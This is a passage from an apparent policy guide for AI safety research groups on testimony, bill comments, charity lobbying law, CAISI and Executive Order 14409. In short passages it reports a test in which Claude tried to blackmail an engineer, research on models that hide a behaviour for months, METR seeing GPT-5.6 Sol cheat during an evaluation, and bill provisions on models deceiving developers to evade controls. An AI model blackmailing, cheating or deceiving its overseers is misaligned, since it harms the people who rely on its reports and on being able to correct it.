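- Give the best available estimate of how often the harm happens, or say that nobody has one.

The presenter should do this while the screen is still on, because members may talk to reporters as soon as they leave. For a session like the one in April, it could take 20 seconds:

> You have seen that these models will answer requests that ordinary chatbots refuse, and that people can get the models easily. The demonstration did not test whether the answers would work, or whether they are better than what a search engine finds. We also do not know how many people are using models this way. Your committee could ask for a study comparing the models' answers with search results, though it would cost money.

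## Testimony, written comments, bill text and the law on lobbying

Hearings, agency consultations and draft bills produce documents that staff, journalists and courts can consult years later, whereas a private meeting leaves little that anyone else can check. Testimony helps most while a committee is still working out what the problem is. Written comments are worth submitting once an agency has asked a specific question, and edits to a bill are worth proposing while its sponsors are still changing the text. Charities such as METR and FAR.AI also need to know which of these activities count as lobbying, because tax law limits how much lobbying they can do.

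### Hearings

The chair of a committee or subcommittee calls a hearing and invites most of the witnesses, usually on the advice of staff. The minority party normally picks one. House rules also let the minority members demand at least one day with witnesses they choose. A researcher who wants to testify therefore needs to be known to committee staff in both parties.

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won the Senate as well as the House, so many of those staff will change in January. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their committees' jurisdiction.

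Witnesses send the committee a written statement before the hearing and then summarise it aloud, usually in five minutes. Methods, error margins and limits belong in the written statement, because it goes into the permanent record even if no one asks about them. Members can send further questions after the hearing, and the answers go into the record too. Someone who was not invited to testify can ask a member to enter a statement into the record, which is much less work.

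A June 2025 hearing of the House committee on competition with China shows how little time witnesses get to answer questions. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the blogger thezvi describes Representative Jill Tokuda raising superintelligence with no time left for an answer. Representative Seth Moulton asked Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, what an international agreement on AI should cover. Beall began with missiles and autonomous weapons, and time ran out as he reached superintelligence.

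Representative Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about two findings from Anthropic's safety research. In one test, its model Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer. In another, researchers had shown that a model could behave normally for months before a hidden behaviour appeared. Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, testified that the company published such research and that testing for hidden behaviour would probably take about a month. Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

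Clark also used the hearing to call for stronger federal testing of AI models. thezvi thinks Clark was too reassuring, though thezvi is a strong critic of how AI companies discuss extreme risks. An independent researcher testifying alongside Clark could have told Dunn how artificial the blackmail scenario was and whether other companies' models behaved the same way.

Congress does not publish a count of witnesses by profession. The table lists the witnesses at four hearings held between April and June 2025 on the direction of US AI policy.

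| Hearing | From companies that make or supply AI | Others |
|---|---|---|
| House Energy and Commerce, 9 April | Micron, Scale AI | Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google; a former deputy energy secretary |
| Senate Commerce, 8 May | OpenAI, AMD, CoreWeave, Microsoft | None |
| House Energy and Commerce subcommittee, 21 May | None | The US Chamber of Commerce, an investment firm, two policy institutes |
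| House committee on competition with China, 25 June | Anthropic | A defence think tank, the AI Policy Network |

Seven of the 15 witnesses came from companies that make or supply AI, and none came from a technical AI safety research organisation. Four hearings from one three-month period are too few to give a rate, and they are not evidence about 2026. Who testifies also depends on the subject of the hearing. In July 2023, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on how to regulate AI included testimony from two academic computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Anthropic's chief executive.

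A researcher invited to testify should prepare for questions outside the research. Members asked Clark about chip smuggling, immigration, energy and jobs, and most of the June hearing was about beating China. If a group has one narrow finding and nobody who can answer questions on other subjects, a written statement for the record is probably a better use of its time.

### Comments to agencies

Federal agencies ask for comments mainly through requests for information and proposed rules. They issue requests for information while they are still deciding what to do, and they have no duty to answer the comments they receive. When an agency proposes a binding rule, the Administrative Procedure Act usually requires it to take comments and respond to the significant ones. A court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored an important objection, so a well-supported comment on a proposed rule has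 some legal force.

The career staff and lawyers responsible for the rule usually read comments first, sometimes with help from contractors or sorting software. Senior officials are more likely to see a summary. A comment can be long, because evidence must be in the record for anyone to rely on it later, but its first page should answer the agency's questions in order. Orpheus gave congressional aides the same long response he sent to the Commerce Department, but it suited the agency better. Extra copies of the same letter add little, but one group's unpublished test results may tell officials something new.

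Agencies commonly allow 30 to 60 days for written comments. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comments on a proposed statement that federal regulation overrides some state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, argued in comments filed on 31 July that the commission has no authority to override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A technical group could not have added much to that legal argument, and should probably save its effort for consultations on testing, security or incident reports.

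A month is not long to run an experiment, so the most useful comments rest on work that a group has already done. A future AI law could make the time even shorter. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on frontier models, would give the Commerce Department 180 days to propose rules, take comments and finish the rules. They would cover companies' safety plans, the licensing of outside assessors, and which changes to a model require a new assessment. To be ready in time, a group would have to start thinking about the rules before the bill became law.

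### The Great American AI Act

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, the nearly 270-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June 2026. It was a discussion draft, so it had no bill number and its sponsors could rewrite it without a committee vote. They wanted feedback from stakeholders, experts and the public before introducing it, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). They opened a mailbox for comments, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

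The draft covered schools, jobs, cybersecurity and research as well as frontier models. It would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the draft would also have given CAISI a basis in law and authorised $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029. That is ten times CAISI's current budget, though Congress would still have had to provide the money in a separate spending bill.

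Much of the early criticism concerned a three-year block on state laws about how companies develop AI models. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the AFL-CIO, the main US trade union federation, objected to it, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports opposition from industry groups as well. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a separate complaint from one safety group, which thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

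#### Where the text depends on technical claims

The most technical provisions are in the definitions. The table compares the definitions in two U.S. House of Representatives texts, the June draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) and the July bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| Subject | June draft | July bill | Technical question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same, but officials may raise the threshold | Does computing power track danger? |
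| Weapons help that counts as a catastrophic risk | Help that is not publicly available | Also excludes information available elsewhere in a substantially similar form | What does a model add to a web search? |
| Incidents that companies must report | Theft of or tampering with a model, failed safeguards, loss of control | Theft or tampering, resulting harm, loss of control, some deception of the developer | Can a company recognise deception? |
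| Adequate safeguards | Expected benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | The same | Can anyone estimate both? |

The July bill would have officials review the computing threshold at least every two years and take account of more efficient training methods, but they could only raise it. More efficient methods let developers reach a given level of ability with less computing, which is a reason to lower the threshold. The best argument for the existing wording is that smaller developers could plan without worrying that the law will suddenly cover them. But the bill already protects most of them, because its main duties apply only to developers that exceed set levels of revenue and AI spending.

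The June wording counted a "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures" as a critical safety incident. Read literally, that could include every successful jailbreak, and the government would receive far more reports than it could use. The July bill dropped the phrase, which may have narrowed the definition too much, since regulators can often learn the most from near misses. For example, if a safeguard against bioweapons fails and a researcher notices before anyone gets hurt, the failure no longer counts unless it fits another category.

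The July bill also added a requirement for companies to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The clause excludes behaviour during an evaluation "designed to elicit such behavior". METR designed its test of GPT-5.6 Sol to measure ability, not to provoke cheating, so the exclusion might not cover the cheating METR saw. But the cheating might still not be reportable, because it might not have been aimed at OpenAI's controls or have raised the risk enough. An evaluator could explain these borderline cases to the drafters better than almost anyone.

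**Weapons.** The July definition depends on a comparison with public information, like the one in the 2025 biology trial. Even with such a trial, scientists would have to help decide whether a clear step-by-step plan is "substantially similar" to the same facts scattered across 40 papers.

Under both versions, the test for safeguards is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An assessor would have to estimate the probability and size of each, and experts disagree widely about the risks. The wording could also allow a model with a high chance of causing a catastrophe if its expected benefits were large enough. That may be a defensible policy, but a member of Congress might not realise that the definition implies it.

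#### Who responded

The sponsors received feedback for seven weeks before introducing the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, credited researchers, experts and civil society groups with improving the bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

Trahan's office then collected praise from nine organisations in *What They're Saying*. The closest to a technical research group was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which studies how to audit AI companies. AVERI said the bill included much of the feedback on the draft, but it still wanted clearer rules on audits and for state laws to remain until their federal replacements were ready. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced",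 but thought it would be difficult to pass.

Fathom, which promotes independent verification of AI, also praised the bill, and asked for it to give the government more ways to make companies fix gaps in their safeguards early. AVERI and Fathom both favour a larger role for outside auditors, so their support for the auditing provisions is unsurprising. Evaluators that hope to become licensed assessors themselves would have a more direct interest, and should disclose it when they comment.

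METR, Redwood Research, Apollo Research and FAR.AI are not among the nine. They may have commented privately, or decided they could not support a bill. A press release of praise also leaves out anyone dissatisfied, and Trahan's does not link any edit to the group that proposed it. Her release is good evidence that the sponsors listened to outside groups, but weak evidence that technical research organisations changed the text.

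#### What has happened since

The full draft could have gone to as many as eight House committees, so the sponsors divided it. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that they turned most of it into 11 bills and that in July the Science Committee approved the ones assigned to it. None had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

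The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which the House sent to the Energy and Commerce Committee and also to the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a combined bill that could get a floor vote in December.

The election changed those plans. Lau and colleagues report that by December, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would expand incident reporting, add audits of companies that use AI to help build new models, and let states keep laws stricter than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that she released a summary on 19 November but not the full text.

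Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January dies, and its sponsors must introduce it again. For a technical group, the weeks before that are probably a better time to comment than the weeks after, since Trahan's staff are still writing. Staff need to know which clause is wrong, what words would fix it, and what the change would cost. A comment on the computing threshold could be this short:

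> Section 3(f)(1) lets the Under Secretary raise the computing threshold but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, models below the threshold may become as capable as models above it are today. We suggest replacing "increase" with "increase or decrease". The drawback is that smaller developers would be less certain whether the law will apply to them.

If a charity sent this comment, it would normally count as lobbying, even though the sponsors had invited comments from the public.

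### What counts as lobbying for a charity

US tax law lets charities lobby within limits but bars them from supporting or opposing candidates. The precise definitions below apply to charities that choose a spending limit under section 501(h) of the tax code.

Direct lobbying is a communication with a legislator or their staff that refers to specific legislation and takes a view on it. It also includes such communications with executive officials who help shape legislation, if the main purpose is to influence it. A discussion draft counts as specific legislation if a charity supports or opposes it. Grassroots lobbying is an appeal to the public that refers to specific legislation, takes a view on it and encourages people to act, for instance by calling their representative.

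Explaining a finding to an aide is therefore not lobbying if nobody takes a position on a bill. Asking a member to write to Google about a model's safeguards is not lobbying either, because a letter is not legislation. But asking for more money for CAISI in a spending bill is lobbying, even if the request seems uncontroversial.

Two exceptions matter most to researchers. The first is for nonpartisan analysis, study or research. Such a paper can conclude that a bill is good or bad if it presents the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own view. The charity cannot send it only to people on one side, and the paper cannot directly urge readers to contact legislators. For example, an evaluator could publish a paper explaining why a legal threshold based on METR's time horizons would be unreliable, include the arguments for having one anyway, and send the paper to offices in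 both parties. If the charity later used the paper in a campaign for a bill, some of the original cost could then count as lobbying expenditure.

The second exception covers technical advice that a committee or other government body requests in writing. The request must come in the body's name, so an email from one member's aide is not enough. The answer must be available to every member of the body. The researcher can include recommendations if the committee asked for them or if they relate directly to the material it requested. Before testifying on a bill, a researcher should ask committee staff for an invitation letter describing what the committee wants to know.

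#### How much a charity can spend

By default, a charity falls under an older rule that lobbying must not be a "substantial part" of its activities. No fixed percentage defines "substantial", so cautious organisations avoid lobbying they could safely do. Most public charities can choose the 501(h) limit instead by sending a short form to the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency. Private foundations cannot, and they face a tax on almost any lobbying, though they can give general grants to charities that lobby.

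The limit depends on what the charity spends on its charitable purposes in a year. For one that spends $4 million, it works out like this:

| Part of annual spending | Share allowed | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $2.5 million | 5% | $125,000 |
| **Total: $4 million** | | **$350,000** |

No more than a quarter of the total, or $87,500, can go to grassroots lobbying. The overall limit stops rising at $1 million, which a charity reaches when it spends $17 million.

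A charity must count staff time and a share of overheads as lobbying spending, as well as travel and printing. If a full-time advocate costs $200,000 a year, a $350,000 limit would cover one and most of a second. That is far more than a research group needs for occasional comments on bills, but a large campaign could exceed it. A charity that spent $400,000 would owe a 25% tax on the extra $50,000, or $12,500. If its lobbying spending normally exceeded 150% of the limit over four years, it could lose its tax exemption.

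### Registering as a lobbyist

The Lobbying Disclosure Act is a separate law with its own definitions. It does not limit lobbying but requires people who do enough of it to register with the House and Senate and report every quarter. An organisation must register when it meets both of these conditions:

- It has an employee who makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least 20% of their working time on lobbying over three months.
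- It spends, or expects to spend, more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter.

An outside lobbying firm must generally register for a client once it earns, or expects to earn, more than $3,500 from lobbying for that client in a quarter. These amounts took effect in January 2025, and the next inflation adjustment is due in 2029. Time spent preparing for contacts, including research done for that purpose, counts towards the 20% threshold. A scientist who visits Washington twice a year will still rarely reach it, but a policy director who spends every Tuesday meeting staff about bills and part of the week preparing probably will.

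Lobbying reports disclose less than people may expect. A *Lobbying Report* (2026) that Jeffrey H. Starr signed on 15 July includes "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence" among its subjects. It names seven lobbyists, two of them former members of Congress. It lists bills on testing AI models, protecting whistleblowers, reporting incidents and controlling chip exports, along with funding for CAISI and for research on AI alignment and control. The *Lobbying Report* (2026) that Starr signed on 20 April names six lobbyists and lists fewer bills.

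Anyone can use the filings to see which bills a group is working on and whether it is adding staff. They show that the lobbyists contacted the House and Senate, but not which offices they met or whether they supported each bill. The July report does not name the Great American AI Act, although the sponsors released the draft during the quarter before Starr signed. Its general entry for "artificial intelligence policy" could cover the draft, so searching filings for a bill's name may miss some of the lobbying on it.

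### Common activities under both laws

The two laws often treat the same activity differently. The table applies to charities that have chosen the 501(h) limit. A "yes" in the last column means the activity counts as a lobbying contact, not that one such contact requires anyone to register.

| Activity | Lobbying under tax law? | Contact under the disclosure law? |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a test result to an aide without discussing policy | No | No |
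| Asking an aide to support or change a bill | Yes | Yes |
| Publishing a balanced analysis that concludes a bill is flawed | No | No |
| Testifying on a bill after a committee asks for advice in writing | No | No |
| Sending written answers to one member's specific questions, with a view on a bill | Usually yes | Usually no |
| Filing a public comment on a proposed agency rule | No | No |
| Privately urging a political appointee at the Commerce Department to change CAISI's tests | No | Yes |
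| Asking the public to call Congress about a bill | Yes, grassroots | No |

The row about one member's questions is the easiest to get wrong. Disclosure law exempts written information that an official specifically requests, even by phone, but the tax law exemption requires a written request from the whole committee. A researcher who gets such a call can answer the factual questions, leave out any opinion on the bill, and offer to give one if the committee asks for it in writing. The charity can also give the opinion and record the hour as lobbying. For a group with a $350,000 lobbying limit, this is often more sensible.

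## Working with the executive branch

Fewer people in the executive branch than in Congress read AI safety research, but more of them can check it. A CAISI scientist can rerun a test, whereas a legislative assistant usually has to ask someone else whether the test is sound. The scientist is less free to talk, though, because much of the government's own testing is classified. A researcher may hand over a result and never learn whether officials already knew it.

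A finding can reach an agency through a published paper, a briefing, a public comment or a company that passes on an outside tester's results. At the White House, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Cyber Director handle much of the work on AI safety. Senior officials there have little time to read papers, so a research group without contacts will usually do better approaching an agency's technical staff, who can judge the work and decide whether to pass it to their superiors.

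Agencies also depend heavily on the sitting president. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns used to work. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. A research group whose relationship with CAISI depended on the director would have had to rebuild it twice in four months.

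### How CAISI deals with outsiders

CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit President Trump's AI Action Plan. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) calls this a sharp change for a White House that had put speed first. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models. The same month, the Commerce Department took down its web page about the three new agreements without explanation.

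These agreements do not give outside researchers any access. A non-profit needs its own agreement, such as the cooperative research and development agreement NIST lists with OpenMined, which builds tools for studying data without exposing it. Under this type of agreement, a federal laboratory can contribute staff and equipment but cannot pay its partner, so a small group would need other funding for the work.

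CAISI's predecessor also launched a consortium in February 2024, with more than 200 companies, universities and non-profits. Members helped develop guidelines for testing and managing AI systems. This work is useful to a group that wants to influence how the government measures a risk, but membership did not include access to unreleased models.

CAISI's published evaluations were once the easiest part of its work for outsiders to use. They included reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and May 2026. In June 2026 the administration told CAISI to stop. Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the instruction.

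Despite the halt, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute released a preliminary assessment in July of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. This is only one case, but CAISI may find it easier to publish with a foreign partner or about a Chinese model.

Members of Congress from both parties objected to the halt. In *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House on 26 June to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help later researchers and warn American businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. In *Khanna letter to Commerce on CAISI* (2026), Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked in August why officials had blocked the reports and why CAISI no longer published results on Chinese propaganda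 in AI models.

Without these reports, an outside group cannot point out mistakes in the government's results or compare them with its own. It may also spend months repeating a test that CAISI has already run.

CAISI has little money to spend on outside work. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, puts its budget at $15 million a year and considers that too small to assess models systematically. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* gives a lower figure and reports that staff have left.

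#### What the 2025 renaming changed

The Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security". Tom's Hardware found that the institute's main job, testing frontier models, stayed largely the same.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift across federal policy from AI safety, such as making systems follow human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from cyberattacks. Officials might therefore be more receptive to a researcher who studies deceptive models if the researcher explains what deception would mean for an agency that uses AI to find flaws in its own networks. This works only if the research supports the connection, and CAISI's staff are among the people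 most likely to notice if it doesn't.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Its text, which the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives in full, sets up a process with five parts:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations. They also set the threshold for a "covered frontier model".
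2. A developer can ask the government whether a model crosses the threshold.
3. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials.
4. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed version also added the Commerce Department, acting through NIST (CAISI's parent body), to the officials whom the three lead agencies must consult, but gave it no decision-making power.

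The threshold concerns only cyber abilities. A model that could help someone design a biological virus would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking. The order therefore provides no obvious way to use much of what technical AI safety organisations produce, including evidence that a model deceives its overseers.

The section on frontier models mentions researchers once, where it directs the agencies to share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The next sentence gives "such a determination" to the NSA's director. Budd took this to mean that the director decides when to share results. The more natural reading is that the director decides which models are covered, since the rest of the sentence lists the officials to consult about that. Neither reading gives researchers a right to see the assessments.

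#### Who can be a trusted partner

The order does not define a trusted partner or list qualifications. Its stated purposes are to promote "secure innovation" and to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. A bank or water company that needs to fix its software fits those purposes easily. An evaluator such as METR could argue that finding a model's flaws early promotes secure innovation. The text allows that argument, but no one would have to consider it.

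Some organisations already had early access by August. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, AI governance consultant De Mooy (2026) puts the number at roughly 100 and says they were chosen without published criteria. De Mooy worries that researchers, small companies and civil society groups will never have the standing to negotiate a place on the list.

### The August security review

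The order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary framework for this process. On 3 August the White House said it had met the deadline but would not say what the framework contained, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that only participating companies would see the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

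The August review therefore puts the order's voluntary framework into practice, but outsiders have to rely on leaks to know how it works. *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), a summary of Axios's reporting by the conservative outlet The Blaze, reports that the review covers closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, and exempts open ones. It adds that during the 30-day review, the models stay in secure environments and AI companies' own employees have limited use of them.

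If the leaks are right, the exemption for open models leaves a large gap. Anyone can download such a model and remove its safeguards, as the NCITE researchers showed members of Congress in April. But reviewing models before release would do little about the many open models from China, whose developers are unlikely to submit them to the NSA.

A coalition of groups from the left and right has asked the White House to publish its framework for testing AI models, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). Stan also notes that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

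#### How voluntary is it?

The order expressly rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. Yet in June, after the president signed it, the government directed Anthropic to disable its new Fable 5 model. In PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, Amrith Ramkumar of The Wall Street Journal explains that officials feared users could get around the model's safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons. De Mooy says the government used an export control order and the shutdown lasted nineteen days. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks before releasing it more widely.

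A company that remembers those nineteen days may not feel free to decline a voluntary review. De Mooy thinks the companies have probably concluded that resisting would hurt them more than complying. A company under pressure from the NSA also has less reason to give outside evaluators any of its scarce time before release.

### The administration's case for a light touch

The White House mainly argues that the United States leads in AI because its industry is talented and the government has refused to burden that industry with regulation. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who now leads federal work on AI, told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high." If rules slow American companies but not Chinese ones, a government that Washington trusts much less could end up with the most capable models.

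The voluntary approach has produced some results. Five leading developers agreed to government testing without a law requiring it, and the framework was ready within 60 days. Congress has not passed a comparable bill. Supporters can also argue that secrecy makes the tests better. If the NSA published its hacking tests, developers could train their models to pass them, and attackers could learn which weaknesses worry the government most.

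That is a good argument for hiding the test questions, but not the whole procedure. De Mooy points out that export controls have long combined public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, with classified methods of assessment. She wants the government to publish the categories of ability that trigger a review, the maximum length of a review, and yearly figures on how many models it reviewed and what it decided, none of which would tell an attacker how to break into anything.

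The Fable 5 episode also weakens the claim that this approach is light-touch. A company can plan around a published rule, even a strict one, more easily than around an order that could arrive at any time. The Congressional Research Service raises the opposite worry, that a voluntary review will miss dangerous models if important developers decline to take part.

### The Federation's criticism and remedy

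The Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit that turns research into policy proposals, has made the most detailed criticism, in a memo that appears alongside its *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. Its first objection is that the NSA helps set the standard for a covered model and then decides which models meet it. If the tests are flawed, nobody outside the process can notice, and the agency might delay a harmless model or let a dangerous one through.

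Under the order, the NSA shares work on the standard with the Treasury and CISA, but the NSA's director makes the final decision and the other officials only advise. The Federation also thinks companies may decline to take part if they cannot check that the government treats them all alike.

The Federation's second complaint is that there are no stated criteria for choosing trusted partners. Early access to a powerful model is commercially valuable, and without criteria officials could favour companies they already know. The Federation cites a similar programme at CISA, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which started in 2021 with large companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft and never published clear membership rules. CISA's advisers later told it to explain how organisations could join.

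The memo proposes a remedy for each problem:

| | Independent assessors | Published criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Who would act | The Defense Department, through four federally funded research centres | NIST, after consulting the NSA, CISA and the public |
| What they would do | Run the classified tests and report whether a model exceeds the threshold | Set out what an organisation must show to become a trusted partner |
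| Estimated cost | $30–75 million in the first year, then $20–50 million a year | $2.5 million once, then under $1 million a year |

The research centres, which include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, already do classified work and do not depend on AI companies for money. The Federation expects them to manage 15 to 30 evaluations a year, with the equivalent of 38 to 58 full-time staff. The NSA's director would still make the decision. The government already divides the work this way when it buys cloud computing, with outside assessors testing the service and an agency deciding whether to accept the risk.

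This arrangement would separate the testers from the companies more than from the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors all four centres. The Federation admits that the centres are not perfectly insulated, but considers them a large improvement on the current system. It rejects CAISI for the job because CAISI has a small budget and the order keeps authority with national security agencies. The memo includes no reply from the government.

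The proposed criteria would help utilities more than independent researchers. A partner would need a record of contributing to a critical infrastructure sector, enough security to protect the model, and logs of how it used the model. METR or Redwood Research might meet the last two but would struggle with the first. If NIST ever asks for comments on such criteria, technical AI safety research organisations should ask for a separate category for evaluators. Without one, explicit criteria could exclude evaluators more firmly than the current lack of criteria does.

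### Clearances and classified results

A government agency, or a contractor that already has clearance, must sponsor a person for a security clearance and show that the work requires it. The investigation can take months. To store classified material, the organisation needs its own clearance, which involves checks on its managers and on any foreign ownership or influence. Non-citizens can rarely get more than narrow access, which is a serious obstacle in a field where many researchers come from abroad, and for a group such as Apollo Research that began in London.

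The larger drawback is the restriction on publishing. Someone who accepts access to classified information takes on a lifelong duty to protect it, and may have to submit later papers for government review. Suppose an evaluator learns the NSA's threshold and then runs its own tests on a public model. The evaluator could not publish whether the model exceeds the threshold, and might have to be careful about calling a score worrying.

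Independent research is less likely to be classified than researchers may fear. With narrow exceptions, such as nuclear weapons design, the government can classify only information that it owns, controls or paid someone to produce. A group that tests a public model with its own money can normally publish the results. It can also send them to CAISI or the NSA without a security clearance, because clearance is needed only to receive classified information in return.

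A small group that wants to do both classified and public work could get clearances for only one or two people. The uncleared staff should choose the group's public research questions, so that nobody has to wonder whether classified information influenced the choice. Before taking on government work, the group should get a written agreement on which methods and results it can publish and how long any review can take.

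Secrecy also keeps evidence from Congress. Few aides in personal offices hold clearances, so a classified result may reach only a handful of committee staff. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told AP that treating model safety as a national security matter pushes aside risks to privacy, consumers and civil rights. A group whose finding matters to both branches should write the unclassified version first.

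### An early-warning system

Suppose a researcher discovers that a public model can reliably break into a common type of hospital software. The company that runs the model, the software's maker, the hospitals and CISA all need to know, but telling everyone at once would also alert attackers. In 2024, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed a system for such cases called coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities. A "finder" would report the capability to a central coordinator in government, which would check the report and pass it to "defenders", the people able to reduce the danger.

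The idea resembles how security researchers report software flaws to the maker privately and give it time to write a fix. A dangerous ability in an AI model is harder to fix. A company can restrict a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall one that people have downloaded. The response may have to come from a business outside AI, such as a DNA supplier checking its orders more strictly.

Parts of such a system exist or are under discussion, but they do not yet connect:

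| What the system needs | Closest equivalent | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A central coordinator | The clearinghouse that Executive Order 14409 told the Treasury to form by 2 July | It handles flaws in software, not dangerous abilities in models |
| Reports from companies | Incident reporting in the FRONTIER Act | Congress has not passed it |
| Reports from independent researchers | Direct contact with a company, CAISI or CISA | No duty on anyone to pass the report on |
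| A warning to Congress | The AI Incident Reporting Act, under which the Commerce Department would notify congressional leaders | It is only a proposal |

The clearinghouse is the most promising of these, because its job already includes checking reports and deciding which fixes come first. But the Congressional Research Service noted a week after the deadline that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for it. The Service also warned that collecting so much sensitive information in federal systems would create a target for attackers.

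A coordinator could also discourage companies from looking hard for dangerous abilities if every report risked another Fable 5 shutdown. A promise that reports would not automatically trigger restrictions would help. Researchers might also send the office too many weak findings, and clear standards for what to report would help with that.

For now, a researcher with a dangerous finding has to coordinate the disclosure. The sensible order is to tell the company first, then CAISI and CISA, and then anyone else who can reduce the harm. The first message should describe the problem without the details needed to reproduce it, and ask for a secure way to send the rest. A provisional publication date also helps because it gives everyone a reason to reply.

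### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The White House accord of 29 September calls for outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks on what models can do, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* Outside reviews are the clearest opening for independent researchers, but AP points out that companies can limit an evaluator's access or stop using its evaluations. The administration has not said how it will monitor whether companies keep their promises. An evaluator that takes on this work should therefore negotiate its own right to publish, as METR's experience with OpenAI shows.

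The accord also makes CAISI's job less clear. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked AP what role government testing plays if companies are also setting up internal evaluations and hiring outside evaluators. One possible role is to check the evaluators' methods and compare results between companies, which an evaluator bound by several confidentiality agreements can't easily do.

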